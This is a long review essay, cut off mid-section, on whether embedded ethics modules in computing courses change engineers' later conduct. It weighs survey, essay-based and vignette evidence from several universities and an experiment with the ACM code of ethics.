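# Do Ethics Modules in Computing Courses Change What Engineers Later Do?

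## What ethics modules are and how they are meant to work

An embedded ethics module is a short unit on ethics that a university places inside a technical computing course and ties to that course's content. It takes one or two class sessions and often includes an assignment. Students in a machine learning class might spend two meetings on what makes a hiring algorithm fair, and students of video game design might discuss addiction. The older arrangement is a standalone course on computing ethics or professional responsibility. Since 2017, modules have spread from Harvard to many other universities, in the hope that graduates who practiced ethical reasoning alongside their technical work will build technology more responsibly. That hope is about practitioner behavior, which means what engineers do at work (the designs they choose, the concerns they raise, the tasks they refuse, the jobs they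 leave) rather than what they say they value.

### Where the idea came from

Universities already taught computing ethics in separate courses, but the people who began embedding it in technical courses doubted that the separate ones influenced students' technical work. *Ethics Integration in CS Theory Courses* (Dougherty, 2026) traces the movement to the mid-2010s, when deployed algorithms had failed in public, computer scientists were calling for a fresh look at professional responsibility, and educators had come to think that standalone courses did not reliably transfer. Transfer means using what was learned in a course in a new setting, such as a job.

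Standalone ethics courses also drew more mundane complaints. *The Effectiveness of Embedded Values Analysis Modules in Computer Science Education* (Kopec, Magnani and colleagues, 2022) points out that the computing curriculum is usually too full for another whole course, that few computing faculty are trained to teach ethics and many would rather not, and that students often find the required course annoying or irrelevant. In *Embedded EthiCS featured in Harvard Gazette*, from Harvard's Department of Philosophy, Alison Simmons, a philosopher who co-founded the Harvard program, allows that standalone courses can be great but worries that they can make ethics look like something that comes after the "real" computer science.

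These are reasons to expect little from standalone courses, but they are not a measured comparison, and Kopec and colleagues say that standalone courses might turn out to work better than modules. Barkhuff, Borenstein and colleagues (2024) surveyed 318 computing educators in the United States for *Considerations for Improving Comprehensive Undergraduate Computing Ethics Education*, and most wanted both standalone courses and modules.

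Harvard's Embedded EthiCS program grew out of a popular elective, a seminar on intelligent systems that the computer scientist Barbara Grosz had designed with ethics running through the whole syllabus. According to Stanford HAI's *Teaching Responsible Computer Science* (2023), some 60 students applied for its 20 places the first time and more than 140 the second, and at the end of the semester students asked for more courses like it. But *Embedded EthiCS* (Grosz, Grant and colleagues, 2018) reports that even students who were committed to ethical reasoning soon forgot about it once they were absorbed in a technical design task. On this diagnosis, the students cared about ethics but needed practice in considering it during technical work. Grosz and colleagues wrote that they wanted to "habituate" students to thinking ethically, whereas a one-off course merely interrupts their technical studies.

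The program gives each participating course a teaching assistant who is an advanced doctoral student or postdoctoral fellow in philosophy. Working with the professor, the assistant finds a topic in the course that raises an ethical problem, prepares and leads one or two class meetings on it, and designs an assignment. The modules are meant to teach students to spot ethical problems in a technology before they arise, reason about them with concepts from moral philosophy, and explain their positions to others. The first module ran in early 2017, and within three semesters the program had reached 14 courses, from introductory programming to big data systems.

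The modest time commitment was part of the appeal. The journal version of *Embedded EthiCS* estimates that each module takes the professor about three hours, and that a philosopher can handle three or four modules a term by working 14 to 20 hours a week. It also describes two conditions for success: the professor should attend the session, and the assignment should count toward the grade, if only a little. Otherwise students conclude that the session is optional. Other universities can easily skip these conditions when they copy the format.

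Grosz and colleagues wrote that no single course with a module would produce ethically minded designers, and that they were counting on a "compounding effect" across the curriculum. The usual study is a survey around a single module, so neither a weak nor a strong result would show whether the effect compounds.

### How it spread, and what changed on the way

By spring 2023, the Harvard program had reached 9,500 students through 47 courses, according to Stanford HAI. It now runs modules in about 24 courses a year, according to *Philosophers and Embedded Ethics* (Basl, Creel and colleagues, 2025), a joint essay by its staff and their Northeastern counterparts. The Harvard program's director, Matthew Kopec, says in Harvard Gazette's *Technically, it's possible. Ethically, it's complicated* (2025) that ChatGPT ended most of the faculty's resistance and that the program now gets more requests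 than it can staff. Grants from the Mozilla Foundation and the National Science Foundation helped other universities follow.

Ethics module programs vary in design. The University of Toronto began a two-year pilot in 2020 with 400 students. University of Toronto's *U of T initiative encourages computer science students to incorporate ethics* reports a later yearly total of more than 8,000 enrollments in computer science courses with modules, counting a student once for each such course. It also describes a plan for every computer science undergraduate to encounter modules in at least one or two courses each year. Most of the modules in University of Toronto's *Modules* take two hours of class time in total. Toronto's teachers build them around fictional stakeholders with names, pictures and life stories, so that students can argue a position without having to present it as their own.

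Stanford also started in fall 2020. Postdoctoral fellows there add lectures, homework and assessments to the core undergraduate courses, according to *Embedded Ethics*, from Stanford's McCoy Family Center for Ethics in Society. MIT's approach differs more from the Harvard model. Teams of students and postdocs wrote ethics questions for the weekly labs of its large machine learning course, and MIT News reports that more than 500 students worked through them in spring 2021. The questions spread a small amount of ethics material over a semester, so they are hardly a module in the sense of one or two sessions. The MIT Schwarzman College of Computing currently lists 16 subjects with such material, including Introduction to Machine Learning and US National Security Policy.

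Northeastern's program began in 2019 and built its modules around one method, Values Analysis in Design. Students now take an introductory course on the ethics of technology before any module, so the program combines the standalone and embedded approaches. Harvard has no such core course and lets each philosopher choose the framework. Applying a finding from one of these universities to the others therefore requires some care.

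### One module in detail

Northeastern's module for DS4400, an undergraduate course in data mining and machine learning, is a good example because Kopec and colleagues recorded it almost minute by minute. Vance Ricks, a philosopher with some formal training in computer science, taught it in fall 2021 in two consecutive 100-minute sessions.

The program's teachers meant the module to dislodge several beliefs that give engineers a reason to stop thinking about moral problems. In their experience, many students think that a technology is just a tool, so any moral problem belongs to its user. Others grant that design raises moral questions but would leave them to a compliance department, assume that the law settles them, or expect a technical fix.

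Ricks opened with two cases from the news, Zoom's automated backgrounds, which failed for people with dark skin, and an Amazon hiring algorithm that was biased against women. Small groups then tried to define fair treatment and fair outcomes. Their answers led into a distinction from political philosophy between procedural accounts, on which a result is fair if a fair process produced it, and patterned accounts, on which a result is fair if the benefits are spread as they should be.

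The groups next played *Survival of the Best Fit*, a browser game by students at New York University Abu Dhabi in which the player tries to design a fair hiring procedure. The class then discussed whether any group had found a procedure that was fair on both accounts. The rest of the session was a lecture, with discussion, on how unfairness enters a system through its purpose, data collection and distribution of burdens, and how to reduce it. One example was COMPAS, software that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend. In all, the session had about 40 minutes of lecture, 40 of group work and 20 of class discussion.

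The second meeting relied more on lecture, which took about an hour. The lecture began with the difference between legal and moral norms of fairness, then introduced Value Sensitive Design, an established approach to building ethical values into engineering systematically. Ricks taught stakeholder analysis as the central exercise of this approach. The designer lists the people who use a system (direct stakeholders) and those who don't use it but are affected by it (indirect stakeholders), identifies the moral and social values at stake for each, and looks for places where serving one value would damage another. For software that ranks university applicants, the admissions officer would be a direct stakeholder and a rejected applicant's family an indirect one. The class tried the method on the hiring game and on an invented admissions algorithm, then discussed how a society might avoid coming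 to depend on unfair algorithms. The module also discussed the case for rejecting some models on ethical or political grounds even if they predicted perfectly.

For homework, groups of students wrote a values analysis of the same admissions algorithm. Graduate teaching assistants from computer science graded the analyses with a rubric that Ricks had written. Northeastern has no doctoral program in philosophy, so it had no doctoral students in that field to do the grading. Kopec and colleagues concede that this probably makes their assignments more modest than those elsewhere.

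The homework requires analysis but no engineering. The machine learning module in Harvard's pilot was closer to engineering work because students had to design a fair hiring algorithm that would reduce disparate impact, meaning worse outcomes for some groups, and defend their design choices. If transfer depends on how closely the practice resembles the later work, that difference could matter, but neither program has tested whether it does.

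### How common ethics instruction is

Two recent counts of ethics requirements in computer science programs give different figures. Weichert, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *'Do I Have to Take This Class?'*, read the degree requirements of 250 programs in 33 countries and found that 33% require a standalone course in computing ethics and 46% do not offer one. Barkhuff and Zegura (2026), in *Mapping Required Ethics Education in Computer Science*, found that 55% of a random sample of 100 US programs require ethics instruction in some form.

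The gap exists mainly because the two teams counted different things. Weichert and colleagues left out ethics taught inside technical courses, so a department with a module in every core course but no separate ethics course would appear in their data as offering no ethics teaching. Barkhuff and Zegura counted both separate courses and ethics taught inside technical ones. The teams also used different samples. Weichert and colleagues took universities from a worldwide top-200 ranking and added the remaining American research universities, while Barkhuff and Zegura drew from all four-year public and nonprofit programs in the United States, including those at small colleges.

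Part of the difference disappears when only American universities are compared. In Weichert and colleagues' data, 45% of US public programs and 26% of private ones require a standalone course, or 40% of the 145 American programs overall. That leaves a gap of 15 percentage points between the two studies. Barkhuff and Zegura found that research universities are more likely than others to require ethics, so their broader sample should have lowered their figure. Embedded teaching, which the narrower count misses, may therefore account for more than 15 points.

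Surveys of students can consist almost entirely of people who have had some ethics teaching. *Cost-of-Ethics Crisis* (2026), a study of job searches by computer science students in Canada and the United States, checked the degree requirements at institutions that supplied about 83% of its respondents. Of those institutions, 56% required a standalone ethics course, and all but one of the rest had mandatory modules. The effects of ethics teaching are hard to study in such a sample because it contains almost no students without that teaching for comparison.

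Machine learning courses, by contrast, rarely include ethics. *How AI Ethics is Taught* (2026) covers 955 publicly available syllabi for AI-related courses at top US universities, and only 83, under 9%, included AI ethics. A future machine learning engineer may well study ethics elsewhere in the degree but never in the course that teaches how to train a model.

### From a class session to a decision at work

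Several things have to go right for a classroom discussion of fairness to affect an engineer's decision years later. The psychologist James Rest proposed in the 1980s that moral behavior depends on four components: moral sensitivity, moral judgment, moral motivation and moral character. For an engineer, these mean noticing an issue, judging what ought to happen, wanting to act on that judgment, and being able to. For example, an engineer's résumé-screening model might give low scores to applicants with employment gaps. She would have to see that this may hurt people who left work to care for children, conclude that the team should change the model, care about that more than about the launch date, and then get the change made.

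**Noticing** ethical problems is the skill a module can most plausibly improve. Stakeholder analysis gives designers a routine for finding people they would otherwise overlook, and Harvard's program began from the observation that students stop looking once they are busy. But in an ethics session the instructor has already told students that an ethical problem is present, whereas at work they will have to notice one without being told.

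**Judging** is the part that philosophers are trained to teach. The DS4400 students learned two accounts of fairness and a reason to think that no formula would settle which one to use. Basl and colleagues argue that judgment matters more in computing than in medicine, law or aviation, where established norms and policies already guide practitioners through many cases. But better judgment may not change what engineers do if they never notice the issue, or notice it and don't act.

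The programs are ambitious about making students **want to act**. The University of Toronto team says it aims to give students the "awareness, skills, and incentive" to take ethics into account. A module can present ethical reasoning as an ordinary part of the job. It can also make students consider what they would give up. In one Harvard module, they played developers deciding whether to make a website accessible to people with disabilities even if they had to do the work in their own time. But the students did not have to give up any real free time, and any motivation they gain from two class meetings has to compete with years of pressure from salary, deadlines and promotion.

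**Being able to act** depends least on the classroom. Rest's original fourth component covered a person's persistence and skill in carrying out a plan. An engineer also needs someone to tell and some chance that a manager will listen. David Malan, who teaches Harvard's introductory course, told the Harvard Gazette that graduates often don't feel in a position to question what a manager asks them to do. His answer is to have students think through such cases well in advance. Practice in explaining an ethical problem, one of Harvard's three skills, should help graduates raise concerns with a manager, and Northeastern hopes its students will know where to find expert help. But courses can't make managers listen or remove similar obstacles at work.

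A module can make engineers much better at noticing ethical issues and still change their conduct only slightly, because the later steps can also fail. Suppose an engineer notices half of the ethical issues in her work, and each of the other three steps then succeeds half of the time. She acts well on one issue in 16, or about 6%. If a module raised her noticing to 80%, which would be an enormous effect for two class sessions, she would act well on 10%. These numbers are invented, and Rest did not think that people go through the components in a fixed order, so the calculation is only an illustration.

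Raji, Scheuerman and Amironesei argued in a 2021 review of AI ethics syllabi, discussed by Weichert and colleagues, that teaching built around individual morality does not noticeably change how students do research or develop applications, and that institutional practices deserve the attention instead. A review of syllabi cannot establish what students later do. But if their argument is right, modules should make students better at noticing and judging ethical problems while leaving their behavior about the same.

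### Four levels of outcome

To check that prediction one has to keep apart several things that people mean when they say a module "works".

| Level | What researchers record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Satisfaction | Whether students liked the module or want more | Agreeing that a session was interesting |
| Attitudes and confidence | What students say they believe, care about and feel able to do | Agreeing that a legal design can still be wrong |
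| Decisions on a task | What people choose in a set exercise | Responding to a short written scenario, or building a feature that raises a privacy problem |
| Conduct at work | What engineers do in their jobs | Changing a design, raising a concern, refusing a task, leaving |

Every study of ethics teaching fits somewhere on this scale, and its position limits what it can show about engineers. The early evaluations at Harvard, Toronto and Northeastern are surveys and belong in the top two rows. The second row includes self-efficacy, which here means a person's confidence that they can notice, raise and handle an ethical issue. A student may gain that confidence and never act on it. Psychologists call the difference between what people say they value or intend and what they do the attitude-behavior gap. Kopec and colleagues acknowledge this gap when they write that only a study that followed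 students into the workforce could show whether the new attitudes survive the pressures there.

A single case can involve more than one level. Malaikah Hussain, a Toronto student, took a module on contact tracing and privacy in her first year. On a later internship, she organized an event about the disposal of electronic waste and the life cycle of the company's technology. She told the university's news service that the modules had been crucial in shaping her approach to her work. The case includes both an attitude, her view of the modules' influence, and conduct, the event she organized. It is harder to say whether the modules led to the event, because in between she had also chosen to take upper-year courses on ethics and computing, and a student who does that might have organized such an event anyway.

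## Surveys before and after a module

Harvard's pilot measured student satisfaction with a short survey after each ethics session. In every course, more than 80% of students agreed that the session had been interesting, and in five courses more than 90% did. *Embedded EthiCS* also reports that in all but two classes, more than 80% of students wanted to learn more about ethics in later computer science courses. About a quarter of the students left comments, most of them positive. The complaints were mainly about particular sessions, where some students wanted more depth or breadth and others wanted more background.

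People deciding whether to continue a program need to know this. But the students answered only once, so the survey can't show how much of their interest came from a session and how much they already had. The popularity of Grosz's elective suggests they already had plenty. Later evaluations mostly use a pre/post survey, in which students answer the same questions before and after a module and researchers treat the change in their answers as the module's effect.

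### Toronto's comparison course

In winter 2021, Diane Horton and colleagues at the University of Toronto added two ethics modules, in weeks 8 and 12, to a second programming course for computer science majors. The modules were about pandemic contact tracing. Students argued on behalf of an assigned stakeholder, such as a health professional, and completed a short writing task worth 1% of the grade. The researchers gave the same survey to these students and to students in a different second programming course that had no modules. *Notes on 'Embedding Ethics in Computer Science Courses'*, a reader's summary of their 2022 paper, describes the design and the scores.

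The survey had six questions about students' interest in ethical issues in technology and their confidence in dealing with them. The researchers combined the answers into a score out of 42.

| Course | Students | Average before | Average after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With two modules | 217 | 28.14 | 32.39 | +4.25 |
| Without modules | 624 | 27.87 | 28.21 | +0.34 |

The students with modules gained about 3.9 points more than the others. That is roughly two-thirds of a point per question on a seven-point scale, or about 0.6 of a standard deviation, which is a lot for two modules. They also liked the modules, rating them an average of 20.2 out of 25 on a separate scale that covered the link to the course, the safety of the discussion, enjoyment and enthusiasm for learning more.

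The comparison course makes this result much more convincing than a before-and-after difference alone. Its students answered the same questions twice over the same pandemic winter, and their score hardly changed, so neither the passing of time nor practice with the survey explains the gain. But the researchers could not assign students to the courses at random. Of the students with modules, 24% were women and 6% were the first in their family to go to university, compared with 38% and 15% in the comparison course. The two groups had almost the same score at the start, which is reassuring, but computing majors may respond more to a session on the ethics of computing than other students would.

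A comparison course also can't rule out that students rated themselves higher out of politeness. The students with modules had just worked with instructors who plainly wanted them to care about ethics, and they probably still remembered the second module well when they answered the final survey. Students in the other course had no such reason to raise their ratings.

### Northeastern's check item

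Northeastern's evaluation included a way to detect that kind of inflation. Kopec and colleagues preregistered the study, putting their plan on record in advance so that they could not later pick whichever analysis looked best. Of the 431 students in the courses, 189 (44%) supplied usable surveys from both before and after the module. The loss of more than half the students is a worry, because those who found the module pointless had less reason to fill in a second survey.

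Four of the survey's items measured moral attitudes, which the modules were designed to change. Another item, included as a check, was unrelated to what the modules taught, so students had no obvious reason to change their answers to it. The attitudes shifted in the intended direction, but answers to the check item also changed.

Suppose, with invented numbers, that average agreement with a moral statement rises by 0.4 of a point after a module, while average agreement with an unrelated statement rises by 0.3. Something other than the lesson raised the unrelated answer, perhaps goodwill toward the instructor or more willingness to use the top of the scale, and it probably raised the moral answer too. Only the remaining 0.1 looks like an effect of the teaching. At Northeastern, two of the four attitude items still show an apparent effect after this comparison.

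The other two may still reflect real changes. A difference between two shifts is harder to detect than a single shift, especially with 189 students. The check item could also have moved for a reason that didn't affect the other items, in which case subtracting its movement removes too much. Many students also agreed with the moral statements before the module began, and someone who starts near the top of a scale can't move far up it, however much they learn. This is called a ceiling effect. The modules probably changed some attitudes, but by less than the raw shifts suggest.

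The survey also had an item about being a "better programmer", which tests whether students regard ethics as part of technical competence or as an addition to it. A student can believe that ethics matters and still think it has nothing to do with writing good software. This distinction led universities to embed ethics in technical courses. The item is hard to interpret, though, because a module on fairness and stakeholders teaches no programming. Students who say it makes someone a better programmer may have broadened their idea of programming, or they may just be praising a class they enjoyed.

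Students also left Northeastern's modules believing that they were better prepared for the ethical side of their careers, a result similar to Toronto's gain in confidence. Northeastern's check item detects a general tendency to answer more favorably after a module, which is a reason to discount both results somewhat. Toronto's comparison course rules out drift over a term, but none of these evaluations used both a comparison course and a check item.

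### Assignments in three Virginia Tech courses

Farghally, Seyam and Ellis (2025), in *Embedded Ethics in CS*, surveyed students in three Virginia Tech courses in spring 2024. Their study had neither safeguard, but far fewer students dropped out of the data. Each course gave a small bonus for completing the surveys. Both surveys were returned by 444 of 570 students in a software design course, 121 of 146 in a data structures and algorithms course, and 38 of 39 in a final-year software engineering project.

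The instructors tied the ethics closely to the technical material. In the algorithms course, students received formulas for the carbon footprint of an algorithm and wrote a page on how better algorithms could make computing more sustainable. After learning about priority queues, which determine what a program handles next, they read about discrimination in queues for donated organs. In the software design course, students built a program that sorts songs into playlists and then debated who owns music made with generative AI. The final-year students had four introductory articles to read but no ethics essays to write. Each team listed at least three ethical implications of the product it was building and explained at the end how it had handled them.

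Students rated, on a five-point scale, their confidence in knowing how ethical issues might arise in their careers, identifying and raising such issues, reasoning about them, and defending a position. In the software design course, confidence rose on all four items. In the algorithms course, it rose on all but identifying and raising issues, and students also came to agree more strongly that ethical implications matter as much as technical content. In the final-year project, only the item about careers rose significantly.

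The weakest result therefore came from the course in which ethics was closest to real engineering. Farghally and colleagues suggest that this is because 38 students were too few to show a smaller change, and because these students had already taken Virginia Tech's required standalone ethics course the year before. Students may also feel less ready to protect privacy after trying to do it in a working product than after only writing about it, because they have seen how hard it is. Their confidence could then stay flat or fall while their competence rises, and a survey of self-efficacy can't distinguish that from learning nothing.

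Only half of the students in the two larger courses wanted similar assignments in other courses, whereas in most of Harvard's pilot classes more than 80% wanted to learn more ethics. The questions were not identical, so the gap is only suggestive. Virginia Tech's algorithms students had four graded writing assignments on top of four large programming projects, and Farghally and colleagues think the extra work put some of them off. The last ethics assignment, which was due when students were finishing projects and preparing for exams, got the lowest ratings, with 44% and 43% of students saying it had helped their ethical reasoning.

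### Testing students instead of asking them

In all of these surveys, students judge themselves. An evaluation at the University of Colorado Boulder used both self-assessment and problems for students to solve, and the two methods gave conflicting results.

*Expanding AI Ethics in Higher Education Technical Curricula* (Jayapal, Hammerman and Chaspari, 2025) examines a graduate machine learning course that included ethics in its lectures, homework and team project, so the teaching was more extensive than a module. In one assignment, students predicted how hireable people were from audio and physiological measurements taken in job interviews, and discussed what would happen if employers used such a system. For the project, they built software to detect depression from speech, checked it for leaks of personal information and bias between social groups, and tried ways to reduce the bias.

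Of the 86 students invited, 38 answered the survey at the start of the course, 66 answered it at the end, and 33 answered both times. The researchers grouped the survey's 28 statements into four attitudes, such as concern for ethics in design and a belief that humans should understand and control what AI does. None of the four changed significantly. Concern for ethics in design had little room to rise, since it started at an average of 2.5 on a scale from −3 to 3.

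The essays did improve. Students read short descriptions of three AI systems and wrote their questions and concerns about them. One system estimated lung damage from X-rays, another listened through people's phones for signs of depression, and the third chose ten job applicants for a company to interview. The researchers scored how deeply each answer discussed the issues it raised, with 1 for a bare mention, 2 for a reasoned description and 3 for an analysis of how different concerns conflict. The average rose from 1.4 to 1.6. Students raised about as many issues as before but discussed each in somewhat more depth.

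This gain is modest, there were few students, and the scorers sometimes disagreed. They agreed on the depth of comments about fairness only about half the time, so the researchers dropped that theme from the analysis, although fairness was one of the main subjects of the course. The researchers also could not tell whether any students had used generative AI to write their answers. But students could do the essays well or badly, so the essays are better evidence of learning than students' ratings of how much they agree with statements.

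The attitude scores were also almost unrelated to the quality of the essays, with correlations between −0.12 and 0.12. Students who strongly agreed that designers must consider ethics were no more likely than their classmates to analyze an ethical problem in depth. If attitudes do not predict what students write in an essay on the same subject, they are a poor guide to what engineers do at work years later. The finding needs repeating elsewhere, because the sample is small and the scores were bunched near the top of the scale, which would weaken any correlation.

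Two older studies used the Defining Issues Test, a test of moral judgment that Rest based on Kohlberg's theory that moral reasoning develops in stages. People taking it read dilemmas and rate how important various considerations are to each decision. A higher score means giving more weight to principles than to self-interest or convention. Jagger (2011), in *Moral judgment in computing undergraduates*, gave the test to two groups of first-year students before and after they took part in the same lectures, debates and decision exercises. *Measuring Moral Judgment in Computing Undergraduates Using the Defining Issues Test*, also by Jagger, reports a small gain in the earlier group. The later study, which was larger and had an experimental design, found no significant effect.

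Jagger thought the later students' lower average age might explain the difference. A simpler explanation is that the small gain was partly luck and disappeared under a stricter design. The test is limited here because its dilemmas come from ordinary life, and a student could learn a lot about biased data without reasoning any differently about those dilemmas. Still, a session that makes students more confident in their ethical judgment does not necessarily improve that judgment, and the evidence that it improves judgment is much weaker than the evidence that it raises confidence.

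### How rarely evaluations go beyond self-report

Few researchers have tested students. In *Teaching Ethics in Computing*, Brown, Xie and colleagues (2024) reviewed 100 papers on university computing ethics published between 1983 and August 2022. Of these, 69 evaluated the teaching, mostly through student surveys, course evaluations and instructors' reflections. Papers rarely evaluated knowledge that students had demonstrated, and Brown and colleagues single out one paper that assessed students' practices. Only five papers had participants outside the classroom, including a laboratory study of how computing students make ethical decisions.

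Four of the papers described a purpose-built questionnaire, and in all four, students agreed or disagreed with statements. Brown and colleagues call for more evidence that one of these questionnaires, Toronto's set of six questions, measures what its designers intend. Its single score adds interest and confidence together, so the same rise could come from greater interest in ethics alone or from greater confidence in dealing with it alone.

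The review covers only the computing education conferences and journals of the Association for Computing Machinery, the main professional society for computer scientists, and its coverage ends before the Virginia Tech and Colorado studies. Virginia Tech's survey still fits the usual pattern, but Colorado's essays are a partial exception.

Part of the reason is that programming courses often have hundreds of students, and software marks much of their work by checking whether a program gives the right output. It can't mark an argument about privacy this way. If students write programs that reflect their own ethical decisions, the programs will legitimately do different things, and a fixed set of checks will fail some of the good ones. Some instructors therefore give marks just for taking part. Brown and colleagues also found that most papers never defined "ethics", which makes it hard to decide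 what a test should contain. A course meant to make students follow a professional code needs a different test from one meant to make them notice who a product harms.

Brown and colleagues report that Justin Hess and Grant Fore, in a 2018 review of engineering ethics teaching, likewise urged educators to define ethics clearly. Hess and Fore found some evaluations that used observation, interviews, focus groups or analysis of homework, but these too were rare.

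### How long the change lasts

Most of the surveys end with the course, but a module's effect would have to last for years to change how engineers behave at work. The founders of Harvard's program expected the effects of repeated modules to compound. Horton's team at Toronto tested part of this idea in 2023 by studying students who had taken modules in several courses.

More modules were not necessarily better, according to the abstract in *Publications and Presentations*, the Toronto Embedded Ethics Education Initiative's own list of its research. A modest number of modules, spaced over the degree, may be enough to sustain positive attitudes and confidence. This would help a department short of teaching time, which could reach more students with the same staff instead of adding a module to every course.

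The finding is less encouraging for anyone who expects each module to make students more committed. But it concerns how students feel about ethics and their own abilities, and their skills can develop differently. Repeated modules might still make students quicker at spotting problems, or better at arguing about them, after their ratings have leveled off, but Toronto's attitude scale could not detect such gains.

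Two smaller studies followed up with students after several months. At Technological University Dublin, 175 first-year students discussed four case studies on the ethics of programming in spring 2021, and their teachers asked them six months later what they remembered. *Measuring the Longitudinal Impact of Teaching Programming Ethics to First Year Students* (2022) reports that some students recalled both the cases and the main issues in detail, while others barely remembered the cases and recalled only general ethical themes. The Dublin team concluded that ethics should run through the whole curriculum so that later courses can remind students of it. The advice is sensible, but the study did not compare students with and without such reminders.

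Forgetting the cases may not matter much, because an engineer can ask where a data set came from without recalling a classroom example about data collection. But the general themes must still be specific enough to prompt that question, and a test of recall doesn't measure whether they are.

McDonald, Akinsiku and colleagues (2022), in *Responsible Computing*, looked more closely at what students could still do. First-year students at the University of Maryland, Baltimore County, studied bias, tracking and privacy, and did design and critique exercises. One group also had regular discussions led by fellow students. The researchers examined the students' project work and interviewed them during the course and again eight months later.

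In Rest's terms, the students were better at noticing ethical problems than at judging them. They were alert to the risks that technology poses to people because of their race or gender and, to a lesser extent, their age. They had much more trouble deciding who was responsible for those risks, what designers should do about bias, and how to protect the people they thought vulnerable.

Over the longer term, the students tended to remember and apply the ethics closest to their own identity. McDonald and colleagues take this as a sign that empathy has limits. This is a problem for the stakeholder exercises in many modules, which are meant to make designers think about people unlike themselves. If students forget fastest what they learned about those people, a team of similar engineers will keep overlooking the same groups even if everyone on it took the module. The finding comes from interviews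 at one university, so it is a hypothesis for larger studies to test. Larger studies have not yet shown how quickly attitudes or skills decline after a module, and apart from Toronto's study of students on work placements, these evaluations don't follow students outside the university.

### Why some students respond and others do not

Even when a class improves on average, some students may have changed a lot and others not at all. Aadarsh Padiyath, a doctoral student at the University of Michigan, used a realist review to look for reasons for such differences. This method is used to study for whom an intervention works and under what circumstances, as well as whether it works on average. The review drew four theories of student acceptance from 13 reports on undergraduate computing courses (University of Michigan School of Information, *First-Paper Friday*, 2024).

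As Jayapal and colleagues summarize it, acceptance depends partly on students' existing ideas about ethics and computing, and on whether they put technical learning first. *Validation of the Critical Reflection and Agency in Computing Index* (Padiyath, Fiesler and colleagues, 2025) lists several reactions that earlier research recorded. Some students find the material too abstract and assume it has nothing to do with practice. Others see the point but can't work out how to raise an ethical issue with people who have power over them at work. Some just want technical training.

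These students need different things. A case from a real company might persuade a student who finds ethics abstract, but it would do little for one who is already persuaded but afraid of the boss. That student needs practice in raising a concern, and perhaps an honest account of what tends to happen afterwards. A standard module serves some students better than others, which may be one reason average effects are often modest. Padiyath and colleagues suggest surveying a class before teaching starts and designing the sessions around what the students lack.

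They built a questionnaire for this purpose and tried it on two samples of American computing students and professionals, with 474 and 464 usable responses. The second sample also reported whether they had ever completed a course in computing ethics or professionalism. The survey had no measurement from before the course and asked about whole courses, not modules, so it can't show what a module does. But it covered many institutions, and no instructor was surveying their own students.

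People who had taken an ethics course were more confident in their ability to deal with ethical issues (standardized coefficient 0.30, adjusted for age, gender, ethnicity and student status). They also had more faith that workplaces respond when employees raise concerns (0.27). Taking a course was more weakly associated with valuing ethics training (0.11). The coefficients are in standard deviations, so the course-takers' advantage was clearest in confidence, as it is in most of the module surveys. People who choose ethics courses may have been more confident to begin with.

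Course-takers also scored higher on techno-solutionism (0.17), the belief that technology can solve any problem. The questionnaire measures it with statements such as "the right techniques can always correct a biased data set". Northeastern's teachers wanted to discourage this expectation of a technical fix. Padiyath and colleagues suspect that some courses present ethical problems as technical puzzles. Techno-solutionism also correlated with faith in workplaces (0.44), so part of what looks like readiness to act may be general optimism. An engineer who is confident because she believes every bias has a technical remedy may be less likely to ask whether her team should build the system at all.

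Confidence had some connection with reported behavior. Among 132 people who had met an ethical problem at work, those who said they had done something about it, such as talking to a manager or refusing a task, scored somewhat higher on confidence in themselves (0.16) and on faith in workplaces (0.21). This gives the module surveys some relevance to conduct, because they mostly measure such confidence. But the associations are small, and the same people reported both their confidence and their behavior. Acting could also lead to confidence, since someone who raised a concern and got a hearing has good reason to feel confident and to believe that employers listen, with or without a course.

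## Experiments on developers' decisions

Experiments can separate cause from effect better than surveys can. Researchers give randomly chosen participants an instruction or a reminder, then record what all the participants decide. In the simpler experiments on computing students and developers, participants respond to short written scenarios called vignettes. In the more realistic ones, they write code or plan a system, and the researchers examine the work.

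### Reading a code of ethics

The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) intends its code of ethics as a basis for ethical decisions. McNamara, Smith and Murphy-Hill, in *Does ACM's Code of Ethics Change Ethical Decision Making in Software Development?* (2018), tested whether it works as one. They recruited 63 students from a third-year software engineering course and 105 American developers with at least five years' experience, and asked them to imagine they had just joined a company as lead developer. About half (29 students and 49 professionals) learned that the company's culture was based on the ACM code, saw a short version of it, and could open the full text in another tab. The others learned only that the culture was based on strong ethical standards. Everyone then responded to 11 vignettes, most of them based on questions that programmers had posted online, by choosing one of two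 actions or saying they were unsure.

One vignette resembled a dispute between Waymo and Uber over self-driving car code that an engineer had taken home. The developer in the vignette could either download data to a personal hard drive and continue the work at home, or stay longer at the office. Only one of the 63 students chose the hard drive, and that student had not seen the code of ethics. Among the professionals, 5 of the 49 who had seen the code of ethics chose the hard drive, as did 6 of the 56 who had not.

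The code made no statistically significant difference on this vignette or any other, for students or for professionals. The result was the same when the researchers left out two students who had probably not read the code properly.

With groups of this size, a null result rules out only large effects. If half the participants without the code chose the better action on a vignette, then by a rough calculation the code would have had to raise that share to about 75% among professionals, or 80% among students, for the study to have a good chance of detecting the change. An improvement from 50% to 60% would probably have gone undetected. On one vignette about intellectual property, 71% of the professionals with the code and 50% of those without it chose the same action, but the difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for testing 11 vignettes. The Waymo vignette also had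 a ceiling effect, since nearly all the students chose to stay at the office with or without the code.

Another vignette resembled the Volkswagen emissions scandal, in which software made diesel cars run cleanly only during official tests. Of the 105 professionals, 42 said they would write software that evades a test, which left plenty of room for improvement. The share was 43% among those with the code of ethics and 38% among those without it. Yet 100 of the 105 also said that ethical behavior was definitely or probably important for success in an organization, so at least 37 people gave both answers. People's general views and particular choices can evidently differ within a single questionnaire, even with no boss or deadline involved.

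The students' answers to this vignette were more hopeful. Nineteen of them mentioned afterwards that they recognized the Volkswagen story. None of the 19 said they would write the software, whereas 12 of the other 44 did. McNamara and colleagues suggest helping developers see the parallels between their own decisions and notorious cases, which many ethics modules already do. But the researchers did not randomly assign which students knew about Volkswagen. Students who follow such news may already care more about ethics, or may have known that writing such software had ended badly.

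Reading a code of ethics is a much weaker treatment than taking a module. It takes a few minutes and involves none of the debate, practice or feedback that students get in a module like Northeastern's. But these participants could consult the code while deciding, whereas an engineer has to remember a module from years before. The comparison group had also heard that ethics mattered to the company, so the experiment measures only what the code adds to a general reminder. It can't show what a module would do, although the result is a bad sign for any session that mostly presents principles.

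### "Just a coder"

Multiple-choice answers reveal little about how people reach them. Hedayati Mehdiabadi (2019), in *Facing Computer Ethics Dilemmas*, analyzed online discussions of three scenarios by two classes at the same university. One class had 33 computer science students taking a course on professional ethics in computing, and the other had 40 students from various other fields taking business ethics and law.

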